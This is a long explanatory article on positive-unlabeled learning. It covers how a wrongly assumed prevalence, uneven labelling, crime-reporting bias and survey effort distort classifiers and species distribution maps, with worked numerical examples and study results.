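The training algorithm works through the data in small batches. If the difference is negative for a batch, the next step changes the network to raise it. The new estimate is biased upwards, but the bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow.

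Both estimates were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. Training used 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabeled digits. For a linear model, the two estimates gave identical results. For a neural network, the unbiased estimate of the training risk fell below zero, and the risk on new digits rose as training continued. With the correction, the risk on new digits stayed low and ended below that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives.

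Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, with 1,000 labelled positives each. The correction again prevented the overfitting. On three of the datasets, the corrected method beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same positives and 250 to about 560 confirmed negatives. On the text dataset, the two were comparable. In all these comparisons, they gave the method the correct π.

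### What a wrong prevalence does

Suppose an analyst trains with an assumed prevalence π′ when the true value is π. The software then minimises

2π′ · FN + F − π′.

For cases with features x, leaving them unflagged adds 2π′ · p(x | y = 1) to this total and flagging them adds p(x). A sufficiently flexible model therefore flags them when

2π′ · p(x | y = 1) > p(x).

By Bayes' rule, p(x | y = 1)/p(x) equals p(y = 1 | x)/π. The condition becomes

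p(y = 1 | x) > π / (2π′).

If the assumed prevalence π′ is correct, the cutoff is 0.5. If the analyst assumes 10 percent and the true prevalence π is 5 percent, the cutoff falls to 0.25, and the model flags cases that are up to three times as likely to be negative as positive. An analyst who knew the true classes would get the same cutoff by weighting each missed positive as heavily as three false alarms. The table gives the cutoff and this implied weight, 2π′/π − 1, for a true prevalence of 5 percent.

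| Assumed prevalence | Cutoff on the true probability | False alarms per missed positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6% | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 7 |

In the first row the model flags nothing. This fits a general result stated by Du Plessis and colleagues, that training fails when the assumed prevalence is half the true prevalence or less. Overestimating the prevalence has no similar threshold for failure, but the model flags more negatives as the overestimate grows.

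The same cutoff applies to the general formula with log loss, the usual loss for models that output probabilities. The model's output is then the true probability multiplied by π′/π, capped at 1. Assuming that 10 percent are positive when the true share is 5 percent doubles every probability below 0.5, so a case with a true probability of 0.25 gets an output of 0.5.

Du Plessis and colleagues also express the error as an effective prevalence, the one for which an ordinary classifier would make the same decisions:

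(2π′ − π) / (2π′ − 2π + 1).

If 5 percent of the crowd is positive but we assume 10 percent, the effective prevalence is 13.6 percent. If 95 percent is positive but we assume 90 percent, it is 94.4 percent, so the same five-point error hardly matters. A rough estimate is good enough when most of the crowd is positive, but the estimate needs to be accurate when positives are rare.

Kiryo and colleagues repeated their experiments with π′ set between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On MNIST, larger errors did more damage, and underestimates did more damage than overestimates. The best results came at 1.1 times the true value on the text and numerical datasets, and at 1.2 times on the colour photographs. The researchers suggest that a larger π′ reduces overfitting by moving training further from the unbiased estimate. These errors were mild, with theoretical cutoffs between 0.42 and 0.63, and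 40 to 50 percent of cases were positive. The results are of little use for predicting what happens when positives are rare and the assumed prevalence is wrong by a factor of two.

### Recent methods

Some recent work still focuses on estimating π. In *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025) consider a model trained in one population and used in another with a different prevalence. They estimate the new prevalence by matching distributions and give a calculable bound on the error. Comparing populations helps because the mixture formula implies that, if only prevalence changes, the gap between a population's features and those of the positives is proportional to its share of negatives. If a region's gap is 1.125 times that of the original woods, its share of negatives is also 1.125 times theirs. An analyst can calculate that this share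 is 90 percent only by knowing the original prevalence, and therefore that 80 percent of the original woods are negative.

Other researchers try to train without π. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples - Finite size sample bounds*, prove how many labelled and unlabeled cases a learner needs under several sets of assumptions, without taking π as known. Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos (2025), in *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere*, train a network that places each case on a sphere. Training pulls the labelled positives towards one direction and spreads the crowd out, and a case scores higher the closer it lies to that direction. Training does not use π, but the formula for the best cutoff contains log(π/(1 − π)), so deciding which cases to flag still depends on prevalence. The paper describes two ways to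 set the cutoff. One estimates the share of positives from the crowd's scores, and the other chooses the cutoff with the best F1 score on validation data, which requires confirmed negatives.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) keeps π as an input and changes the loss. When positives are rare, the many easy negatives in the crowd dominate the risk. The paper therefore uses focal loss in the non-negative formula. Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each case by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability the model gives to the target class. The multiplier is 0.001 when p = 0.9 and 0.729 when p = 0.1, so training concentrates on the cases the model gets wrong.

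The tests of the method used 14 datasets with between 1 and 14 percent positives. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. For random scores, it is about equal to the proportion of positives. The table shows the results with a random quarter of the positives labelled, and all the methods in it combine many decision trees.

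| Method | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Crowd treated as negative | 0.22 |
| Unbiased risk | 0.37 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.43 |
| Non-negative risk with focal loss | 0.52 |
| Random forest adapted to PU data | 0.52 |
| Trained on the true classes | 0.65 |

Zavitsanos and Paliouras varied the assumed prevalence from a quarter of the true value to four times that value. The results changed little, though large underestimates did the most harm. They call the method robust, but their measure depends only on how the model ranks cases, and a wrong prevalence mainly moves the cutoff. A user who flags every case above 0.5 could still flag far too many cases or none.

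They also applied the method to misstatements in the annual reports of US companies, where about 1 percent of 47,086 reports were positive. To imitate delays in detection, they hid the misstatements that were still undiscovered by the test year, about 40 percent of the positives in the training data. They measured the share of true misstatements among the top R reports, where R is the number of misstatements in the test year. A neural network that treated the crowd as negative scored 17.6 percent, and the same network with the new risk scored 19.1 percent. The gain is small, but it could help an auditor who can read only the highest-ranked reports and needs no cutoff.

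*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained in advance for use on all datasets. It is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 1.23 million parameters. The user supplies the labelled positives and the crowd, and the model outputs a probability for each member of the crowd without further training. It learned to do this from millions of artificial datasets. Randomly generated networks produced their features and classes, so the true class of every case was known during training.

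On 20 tasks made from real datasets, the method's average AUC was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of four other methods. It also had the highest accuracy, at 0.802 compared with 0.786 for the next best, and its F1 score was level with the best.

The user doesn't enter a prevalence, but the artificial training datasets contain an assumption about it. By the end of training, the share of positives in their crowds was spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent. When real data fit several values of π, the model's output depends on how common each value was in training. The test crowds were meant to be half positive, the middle of the training range, so the tests don't show how the model would do with a crowd that is 1 percent positive. Liu and colleagues say performance outside the training range is not guaranteed. The model also doesn't estimate π, which they acknowledge limits its use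 where someone needs a calibrated cutoff.

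## What does the model learn if some positives are likelier to be found than others?

When the labelling probability varies from case to case, the positive-versus-unlabeled classifier estimates the chance of being positive multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and labels a positive of that kind:

g(x) = e(x) · p(y = 1 | x).

This is Elkan and Noto's derivation without its last step, which replaced e(x) with a constant. The equation assumes only that negatives are never labelled. It holds even when labelling depends on facts missing from the records, such as a patient's income, because e(x) is then the average chance that a positive with features x is labelled.

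The value of e(x) often varies. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: blocklists of malicious internet traffic tend to contain the widely known kinds, and doctors mostly diagnose diseases they understand well.

Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each. In district A, 2 percent of people have a disease and clinics have diagnosed half of them. In district B, 4 percent have it and clinics have diagnosed a tenth of them.

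| District | Ill | True probability | Share of the ill with a diagnosis, e(x) | Diagnosed | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2% | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| B | 400 | 4% | 10% | 40 | 0.4% |

If the district is the only feature, the classifier scores residents of A two and a half times as high as residents of B, although they are half as likely to be ill. Ranking everyone in A above everyone in B gives an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing. More data would only bring the scores closer to 1 percent for A and 0.4 percent for B.

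Dividing by a constant doesn't help. Clinics have diagnosed 140 of the 600 ill people, so c is 0.233, and dividing by it gives corrected probabilities of 4.3 percent for A and 1.7 percent for B. Their average, 3 percent, is the true prevalence across the two districts, but an analyst who relied on the separate figures could still send the screening van to the wrong district.

The same thing happens when the crowd is a separate sample. Bekker and Davis give the distribution of the labelled positives as

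p(x | s = 1) = (e(x)/c) · p(x | y = 1).

District A has a third of the ill people but 71 percent of the diagnosed ones, and the classifier learns to recognise diagnosed people. In this design the odds, g(x)/(1 − g(x)), are proportional to e(x) · p(y = 1 | x), so the classifier again gives District A the higher score.

### Where differences in e(x) come from

A label often requires several steps, and e(x) is the product of their probabilities. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (Kato, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which a system shows an item to a user, the user responds, and the analyst sees only the positive responses. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a medical example, in which a doctor has to test the patient and then store the result. Small differences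 at each step can compound. If both steps are half as likely in one place as in another, e(x) is a quarter as high there.

With crime, the first step is the victim's decision to tell the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite US survey estimates that victims reported 63 percent of robberies but 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Reporting also varies by place. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research in which people were more willing to report crimes if they saw the police as just and legitimate, which mattered more than whether they thought the police were effective.

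Bogotá is one of the few cities that measure crime and reporting separately for each district. Its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents, asking whether they were victims of a crime that year and whether they reported it. Akpinar and colleagues used the results for the first half of 2014. Multiplying a district's victimization rate by the share of victims who reported gives the share of residents who were victims and told the police, which is all a police database could show.

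| District | Victims | Share of victims who reported | Victims who reported, as a share of residents | Rank by victims (of 19) | Rank by reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3% | 1 | 14 |
| Antonio Nariño | 15% | 33% | 5.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Usme | 9% | 33% | 3.0% | 16 (tied) | 7 |
| Suba | 5% | 19% | 1.0% | 19 | 19 |

Usaquén had the city's highest rate of crime victims and its lowest rate of reporting. In police records, it would look safer than Usme, where people were half as likely to be victims.

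Akpinar and colleagues then simulated six years of crime that matched the survey. They trained a forecasting model on the reported crimes alone and had it pick the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime each day. The model resembled the one published by PredPol, a company that sold such software to police forces. In Usaquén it picked on average 20 percent as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, it picked 26 percent too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent reported, needed on average 2.7 times as much crime to be picked as one in Kennedy. The same model trained on all crimes, reported or not, picked about the right number everywhere, so the errors came from the reporting. Real forecasts would have other errors as well, because here the crimes were simulated with the same type of model that forecast them.

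### When the ranking survives

Take two kinds of case with true probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is higher, and labelling probabilities e₁ and e₂. The classifier puts them in the right order when e₁p₁ > e₂p₂, or equivalently when

e₂ / e₁ < p₁ / p₂.

The model still ranks two groups correctly when positives are easier to find in the group where they are rarer, as long as the groups differ less in how easily positives are found than in how common they are. People in district B are twice as likely to be ill as people in district A, so the order would survive if ill people in A were less than twice as likely to have a diagnosis as ill people in B. They are five times as likely, so the order reverses. In Bogotá, people in Usaquén were twice as likely to be victims as people in Usme, but victims in Usme were 2.5 times as likely to report, which is also enough to reverse the order.

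The whole ranking is correct only if every pair meets this condition, so the product e(x) · p(y = 1 | x) must rise whenever the true probability rises. Bekker and Davis prove that it does if e(x) increases with the true probability, meaning that more obvious positives are easier to find. They consider this natural in many applications, since diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. Suppose 80 percent of patients with severe symptoms have a disease and doctors diagnose 60 percent of those, while 20 percent of patients with mild symptoms have it and doctors diagnose 10 percent of those. The scores are 0.48 and 0.02. The severe group correctly ranks higher, but its score is 24 times as high when its patients are only four times as likely to be ill. Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, assume a condition of this kind.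 Their method learns a score that ranks cases correctly, and the user then has to choose a threshold.

The ranking becomes unreliable when something makes positives easier to find without making cases more likely to be positive. Suppose doctors diagnose 30 percent of ill people who live near a clinic and 20 percent of those who live far away. A group near the clinic with a true probability of illness of 0.20 scores 0.06. A distant group needs a true probability above 0.30 to score higher, so every distant group between 0.20 and 0.30 ranks below a group that is less likely to be ill. The ranking is still useful if few cases fall in that range, as when most distant groups are far above 0.30 or far below 0.20.

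Because e(x) can't exceed 1, g(x) is never higher than the true probability. A case that scores above 0.5 is therefore more likely positive than not, however uneven the labelling is. In the two districts, the highest score is 0.01, so no case there reaches that threshold.

### Why the data cannot separate the two factors

An analyst who sees a low score can't tell whether positives are rare among such cases or whether nobody has found them. The proof takes a few lines. In the single-sample design, the data can reveal only two things: how common each kind of case is, p(x), and what share of each kind has a label, g(x). Choose any function m(x) that lies between g(x) and 1 and suppose that it is the true probability. Then set the labelling probability to

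e′(x) = g(x) / m(x).

This ratio lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid probability, and multiplying it by m(x) gives g(x) again. (If m(x) is 0, then g(x) is 0 too, and any value of e′(x) will do.) Since p(x) and g(x) haven't changed, every possible dataset is exactly as probable as before. Without further information, therefore, no training method can favour one choice of m(x) over another, however large the sample.

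Each row of this table would produce 100 diagnoses in district A and 40 in district B:

| Account of the data | Ill in A | Share diagnosed in A | Ill in B | Share diagnosed in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is ill | 1% | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| The truth | 2% | 50% | 4% | 10% |
| The districts are equally ill | 5% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Everybody is ill | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0.4% |

The data don't even show which district has more illness. Prevalence across the two could be anything from 0.7 to 100 percent. Under random labelling, the upper limit would have been 70 percent. We could also have learned c for everyone from one group known to be entirely positive, but here we can learn e(x) from such a group only for cases like its own members.

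Software that estimates both factors can end up with the values in the first row. In their 2018 paper on the selected-at-random assumption, Bekker and Davis warn that setting e(x) to 1 everywhere "explains the observed data perfectly", so their algorithm pushes e(x) down during training. *PUe* (2026) trains a network to estimate e(x) and adds a penalty because the estimates can otherwise drift towards 1 for the labeled cases and 0 for the unlabeled ones.

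The equation is also symmetric, because swapping the two factors leaves the product unchanged. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) assume that both factors follow logistic curves and prove that the data then determine the two curves but not which curve belongs to which factor. An analyst could end up with one curve for illness and one for access to clinics, and would need outside knowledge to tell them apart. Other methods make different assumptions, such as that e(x) depends on only some of the features.

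This ambiguity is serious for conditions that people hide. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, cite an estimate that about 25 percent of true cases of intimate partner violence are diagnosed, and that the share varies between racial groups. Fewer diagnoses in one group could mean less violence or more missed cases. Crime records are ambiguous in the same way. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but states that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

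### Wrongly confirmed positives

So far every label has been correct. If people sometimes confirm a negative by mistake, the score gains a second term. Writing f(x) for the chance that a negative with features x gets a label, p(s = 1 | x, y = 0),

g(x) = e(x) · p(y = 1 | x) + f(x) · (1 − p(y = 1 | x)).

*Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (2018) includes both terms at first, then drops the second, which accounts for mistaken labels, as is normal in PU learning. When positives are rare, this term can be large even if mistakes are rare. Suppose clinics in the two districts wrongly diagnose one healthy person in 200. That adds 49 false diagnoses to the 100 true ones in A and 48 to the 40 in B, so more than half of the diagnoses in B are wrong. The guarantee about high scores also no longer holds, because g(x) can exceed the true probability.

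Jain, White and Radivojac, in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, describe a contaminated set of positives as a mixture. If a share β of the labelled cases is truly positive, then

p(x | s = 1) = β · p(x | y = 1) + (1 − β) · p(x | y = 0).

Some cases labelled positive are actually negative, for example because of errors in identifying proteins by mass spectrometry, or because Facebook users click "like" on posts they don't like. The formula assumes that the correctly labelled cases are a random sample of the positives and the mislabelled ones a random sample of the negatives. Under that assumption, contamination weakens the ranking but doesn't reverse it, provided the share of positives among the labelled cases (β) is greater than their share of the population (π).

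Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the museum's 1,200 bird records from a region of 1,200 woods are misidentified birds from random empty woods. In the third column of the table, plantations, which never hold the bird, now have some records, but the order is still right.

| Kind of wood | Records per wood, all correct | A fifth wrong, from random empty woods | A fifth wrong, all from empty young woods |
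|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Young | 2.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Plantation | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Real mistakes are seldom random, because people confuse positives with things that resemble them. In the last column, the collector mistook a similar species for the first one. The similar species lives in the young woods where the first is absent. Four fifths of the records are still correct, but young woods now rank above old ones.

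A broad definition of "positive" has the same effect, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a clinic wants to find people with undiagnosed type 1 diabetes, but its records don't distinguish type 1 from type 2. Among 1,000 younger patients, 5 have type 1 and 2 have type 2. Among 1,000 older patients, 3 have type 1 and 150 have type 2. Even if doctors have diagnosed all of them, the classifier scores the younger patients at 0.7 percent and the older ones at 15.3 percent, although the younger ones are more likely to have type 1. Because 95 percent of the labelled patients have type 2, the model mostly learns to recognise type 2. Its scores are correct for diabetes in general, which is what the labels record.

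### Training on both classes

Uneven searching does much less damage when the searchers also record the negatives they find. Suppose somebody checks a case with a probability a(x) that depends only on its features, and writes down the answer either way. Among the checked cases with features x, the share of positives is

a(x) · p(y = 1 | x) / [a(x) · p(y = 1 | x) + a(x) · (1 − p(y = 1 | x))] = p(y = 1 | x).

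If clinics record negative results as well as positive ones, the search effort a(x) appears in every term of the positive share and cancels. Suppose they test a random half of district A and a random tenth of district B. On average, they find as many ill people as before, 100 in A and 40 in B, but they also record 4,900 healthy people in A and 960 in B. The positive share is 100 in 5,000, or 2 percent, in A and 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent, in B, so a classifier trained on these results ranks the districts correctly. If the clinics store only the positive results, the healthy people they tested go back into the unlabeled crowd and the scores return to 1 percent in A and 0.4 percent in B.

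Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Sakai and Shimizu, 2019) defines it as a difference in the distribution of inputs between training and use while the relation between input and output stays the same. Even so, the estimate for B is less precise than the one for A because it rests on a fifth as many tests. A model too simple to capture the true relation will also fit the heavily tested district better at the expense of the other.

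The cancellation fails if the decision to check depends on something that predicts illness and isn't among the features. Suppose doctors in B test people who complain of symptoms, but the records omit the complaints. If they test half of the 400 ill people and a tenth of the 9,600 healthy ones, they record 200 positives and 960 negatives. A classifier trained on these results would put the probability of illness in B at 17 percent, more than four times the true 4 percent.

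## What have ecologists found when they map species from sightings alone?

When ecologists map a species from sightings alone, the map often shows where people looked instead of where the species lives. They know this from regions where other researchers have surveyed the same species systematically and recorded absences as well as presences.

Ecologists build a species distribution model from records of where people found a species and maps of conditions such as temperature, rainfall and soil. They fit a function that relates the records to the conditions, then apply it to every site in the region. Conservationists use the resulting maps to choose land to protect, plan for climate change and predict where an invasive species could spread.

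### How Maxent works

Maxent, short for maximum entropy, is one of the most widely used methods. It treats the records as random draws from an unknown probability distribution over the sites in a region. It requires the average of each feature under the estimated distribution to match its average at the recorded sites. Many distributions meet this condition, and Maxent chooses the most even one, which has the highest entropy, −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of site z.

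Suppose a region has three sites with 0, 50 and 100 percent forest cover, and the average cover over all the records is 71 percent. An even distribution would give each site a third, but its average cover would be only 50 percent. Each distribution in this table has the right average:

| Distribution | 0% cover | 50% cover | 100% cover | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records from the bare site | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
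| No records from the middle site | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Maxent's choice | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

In Maxent's choice, the probability doubles with each step in forest cover. The solution always has this exponential form:

p(z) = exp(β · x(z)) / Σ exp(β · x(z′)),

where β holds one weight for each feature and the sum runs over all sites. The software also creates squares, products and step functions of the original features, so the fitted response to forest cover can bend or level off. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

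Maxent estimates the chance that a record comes from a particular site. If the records are a random sample of the species' locations, then by Bayes' rule, multiplying this chance by the number of sites and the prevalence π gives the probability that the species is present at that site. For the fully wooded site this is 3 × 0.57 × π, or 1.71π, so the modeller again needs a value of π from another source.

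### Three methods, one model

Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, showed that Maxent gives the same answer as a method with a different motivation. An inhomogeneous Poisson process is a model of points scattered at random, more densely in some places than in others. For sightings, the intensity λ(z) is the expected number per square kilometre at location z, and the usual form is

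λ(z) = exp(α + β · x(z)).

Finding the parameters that make the observed records most probable takes two steps. The first chooses β so that the feature averages match, which is Maxent's condition. The second sets α so that the expected number of sightings equals n, the number of records. The fitted intensity is therefore Maxent's distribution multiplied by n. Since n usually reflects how many records people submitted, the second step seldom adds information about the species.

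Logistic regression of the records against random background points estimates the same β if the intensity has the exponential form. Real intensities seldom do, and then the estimate also depends on the ratio of records to background points. Fithian and Hastie prove that giving every background point a very large weight removes the discrepancy. Maxent is therefore closely related to a positive-versus-unlabeled classifier, even though it was designed to estimate a distribution, and it has the same weakness when people search unevenly.

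Fithian and Hastie also question what "probability of presence" means on such a map. In one map of the willow tit in Switzerland, the phrase meant the chance of at least one bird along a survey path through a one-kilometre square. The chance would be higher in a two-kilometre square and lower in a 100-metre one. Sightings aren't tied to squares of a set size, so at best they show relative intensity, for example that a species is three times as dense in one valley as in the next.

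Estimating even relative intensity requires every individual to have the same chance of being reported. Otherwise, the sightings combine the density of animals with the chance of a report, just as g(x) combines p(y = 1 | x) with e(x). Koala sightings in Australia cluster near roads and cities, and nobody can tell from these records alone whether koalas avoid roads.

### An artificial species in Ontario

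Phillips and colleagues invented a species and placed it on a real map of Ontario, Canada, to show how much uneven searching can distort the results. The species was certain to be present where every environmental variable was in the middle 40 percent of its range, and each variable outside that band lowered the probability by up to 30 percent.

Simulated surveyors sampled the southern quarter of Ontario evenly and the northern half b times more thinly, with a gradual change in between. This pattern roughly follows the province's population and roads. The researchers varied b from 1 (even sampling) to 100. Each time, the surveyors visited sites until they had found the species 200 times, and they also recorded the sites where it was absent.

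The researchers then trained two models with boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. One model used the 200 presences and the recorded absences. The other used the same presences and 10,000 unlabeled points chosen at random from the whole province.

The predictions of the model with absences stayed highly correlated with the true probability of presence, even when b was 100. The presence-only model's predictions quickly became less accurate as b rose, and at b = 50 its map only weakly resembled the true one. Even this difference in sampling may be mild, since the paper cites research on plant collecting in which effort varied by a factor of tens of thousands.

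The model with absences did well because survey effort cancels out when surveyors record both presences and absences, as it did for clinics that also recorded healthy people. This requires surveyors to visit at least some sites of every kind.

Uneven effort harms a model only if the well-visited places also differ in their features. Several of Ontario's environmental variables change from north to south, so a model can use them to distinguish the south from the north. If people had visited a tenth of the sites of every environmental type, a model based on those features could not learn which sites had been visited, even if they were all in one corner of the province.

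### Giving the crowd the same bias

When nobody has recorded absences, the modeller can still choose which unlabeled background points to use. Phillips and colleagues proposed drawing them with the same bias as the sightings. For instance, if botanists record plants within 100 metres of a road, the background points should also lie within that distance.

To see why this works, suppose that both samples contain only visited sites. For a site with features x, Bayes' rule gives

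p(x | y = 1, visited) / p(x | visited) = p(y = 1 | x, visited) / p(y = 1 | visited).

The left side compares the sightings with the crowd, which is what the classifier learns to do. The denominator on the right is the prevalence among visited sites, a constant. If visits don't depend on the species' presence once we know x, then p(y = 1 | x, visited) equals p(y = 1 | x). The classifier's output becomes

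g(x) = 1 / (1 + r′/p(y = 1 | x)),

where r′ = ((1 − q)/q) · p(y = 1 | visited) and q is the share of sightings in the training data. This is the formula for unbiased samples with a different constant. Survey effort has disappeared, and the ranking is correct.

Suppose the region has 1,200 woods, and birdwatchers visit half of the young woods but only a tenth of the old woods and plantations, which are further from the road. They report the bird from every occupied wood they visit.

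| Kind of wood | Woods | Visited | Sightings | Sightings per wood | Sightings per visited wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 | 20 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Young | 120 | 60 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Plantation | 880 | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier trained with all 1,200 woods as the unlabeled crowd wrongly ranks young woods above old ones. Using only the visited woods as the crowd corrects the order and gives the true ratio of old to young, 1.8.

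The method fails if visits depend on the species' presence in a way that the features don't capture. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant, which colonises disturbed ground and is therefore more common near roads and towns than elsewhere in the same climate. Suppose it grows at 40 percent of roadside sites and 5 percent of other sites in that climate. If botanists stay near roads, both samples come from roadsides, and the model applies the roadside figure to every site with that climate. Adding disturbance to the features would solve this if botanists also visited some undisturbed sites.

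The same idea works for Maxent. If people choose sites according to a distribution σ, the recorded sites follow σ multiplied by the species' own distribution. Maxent normally looks for the most even distribution that matches the feature averages. A corrected version looks for the matching distribution closest to σ, then divides σ out. The modeller can do this with just a sample of sites drawn from σ, used as the background.

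Usually nobody has recorded every visit, but records of other species show where people went. A target group is a set of species that people observe or collect by the same methods, such as all birds or all vascular plants. The target-group background is the set of sites where someone recorded a member of the group.

### The test on 226 species

Phillips and colleagues tested the target-group background on 226 species from six regions: Ontario, Switzerland, New Zealand, South America and two parts of Australia, the Wet Tropics and New South Wales. Each species had between 2 and 5,822 sightings, with a median of 57. Separate surveys, used only to test the models, had recorded whether each species was present or absent at 102 to 19,120 sites. The researchers compared four methods, running each with 10,000 random background points and again with the target-group background.

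| Method | AUC, random background | AUC, target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Generalised additive models (smooth curves) | 0.699 | 0.737 |
| Adaptive regression splines (jointed straight lines) | 0.696 | 0.726 |

Changing the unlabeled background data raised the average AUC by 0.031, about the same as the difference between the best and worst methods. A modeller who chose the best algorithm but kept the default background would have missed about half of the available improvement.

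To measure the bias in each group's records, the researchers trained Maxent to distinguish the recorded sites from random ones. The model's AUC was 0.95 in Ontario, where almost all the records come from the south, and 0.71 for plants in New South Wales. The target group helped more when the records were more biased, with a rank correlation between bias and improvement of 0.75 to 0.90, depending on the method.

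The largest gain was for the Golden-crowned Kinglet, a small bird that lives across most of Ontario and favours old conifer stands. With random background, Maxent's AUC was 0.338, much worse than guessing. Its map resembled a map of survey effort, with high scores in the south. With target-group background, the AUC was 0.841, and the map mainly excluded the southern tip of Ontario, the only part where most of the forest is deciduous. The AUC of boosted trees rose from 0.292 to 0.865. The new Maxent map still wrongly gave high scores to the far northeast, where there is little evidence of breeding.

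The result also explained why BIOCLIM, an envelope method that ignores the background, had been among the best methods in Ontario in an earlier comparison but among the worst in every other region. Randomly chosen background points had made the other methods less accurate in Ontario, but BIOCLIM didn't use any. With target-group background, all four methods in the table outperformed BIOCLIM in every region.

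Some of the target-group sites held sightings of the species being modelled, so the unlabeled crowd contained known positives. Removing those sites left the AUC of boosted trees at 0.754 and lowered that of the additive models only slightly, from 0.737 to 0.732.

Part of the improvement may come from similarity between the training and test sites. The surveyors who collected the test data often worked in the same kinds of places as the people who made the sightings, so a target-group crowd also concentrates training on the conditions in the test. For the three regression methods, the gain followed this similarity more closely than the bias in the training data. The reverse was true for Maxent, and Phillips and colleagues concluded that correcting the bias was enough to explain its gain. The gains also depend on testing against recorded absences, because scoring the same models on sightings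 and random points makes the uncorrected Maxent look better.

The average AUC fell only in South America, and only for two of the methods, Maxent and boosted trees. The decrease was small and could easily have been due to chance. South America's records were among the least biased, so there was less to correct. Phillips and colleagues warn against trusting predictions for conditions that nobody has sampled, because neither the sightings nor the crowd contains any information about them.

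### A target group has habitats of its own

A crowd of visited sites cancels survey effort, but a crowd of other species' records also depends on where those species live. van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, show this in one line. Let a_s(x) be the abundance of species s at a site with features x, and let e(x) be the observation effort, which they assume is about the same for every species. The share of all records from such sites that belong to species s is

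a_s(x) · e(x) / Σ a_t(x) · e(x) = a_s(x) / Σ a_t(x),

where the sum covers every species t in the group. The effort cancels, but the total abundance of the group remains in the denominator. They call the result relative occurrence. It describes how large a part of the local community a species makes up, so a species can score low in its best habitat if many others also thrive there.

Suppose a visit to an old wood yields records of 12 bird species on average, and a visit to a young wood yields 4. The 20 visited old woods then supply 240 records, and so do the 60 visited young woods. The bird accounts for 18 of the old-wood records (7.5 percent) and 30 of the young-wood records (12.5 percent), so young woods again rank above old ones.

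Counting each visited site once would restore the right order here, and Phillips and colleagues built their background from sites. Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches* that this works properly only if all the sites received similar effort, because a wood visited once counts the same as one visited every morning. Phone apps also attach separate coordinates to each sighting, so there may be no natural "site" to count. Botella and colleagues therefore studied a crowd made of individual records.

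Ecologists have proved that a Poisson model estimates the species' density multiplied by survey effort when the crowd is uniform, and the species' density divided by the group's combined density when the crowd is a target group. The second estimate doesn't depend on effort, but it is unbiased only if the group as a whole is equally common in every environment.

Their simulations placed species along a single environmental gradient from −5 to 5. In one case the species was most common at −4, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while survey effort followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Sightings follow the product of the two curves, which peaks at about −1.2. With a uniform crowd, the model put the species' optimum there, where the species is less than a fifth as common as at its true peak. With a target group spread almost evenly along the gradient, the model recovered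 the correct curve.

The target-group crowd did badly when the group had a strong preference, because dividing by the group's density pushes the estimate away from the places the group favours. In another simulation, the species peaked at −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the group peaked at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The ratio of the two curves peaks at about −2.3 and has a standard deviation of 2.3, so the species seems to tolerate a much wider range of conditions than it does. The error was even larger for species at the edge of the group's range.

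Botella and colleagues advise modellers to choose a group whose members together are common across as many environments as possible, and to include generalists and the species of interest. They advise against the method for species that live where the rest of the group is scarce. If a mountain plant were modelled with a target group of lowland plants, for example, the unlabeled crowd would contain hardly any points from its habitat.

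### Checking against known effort

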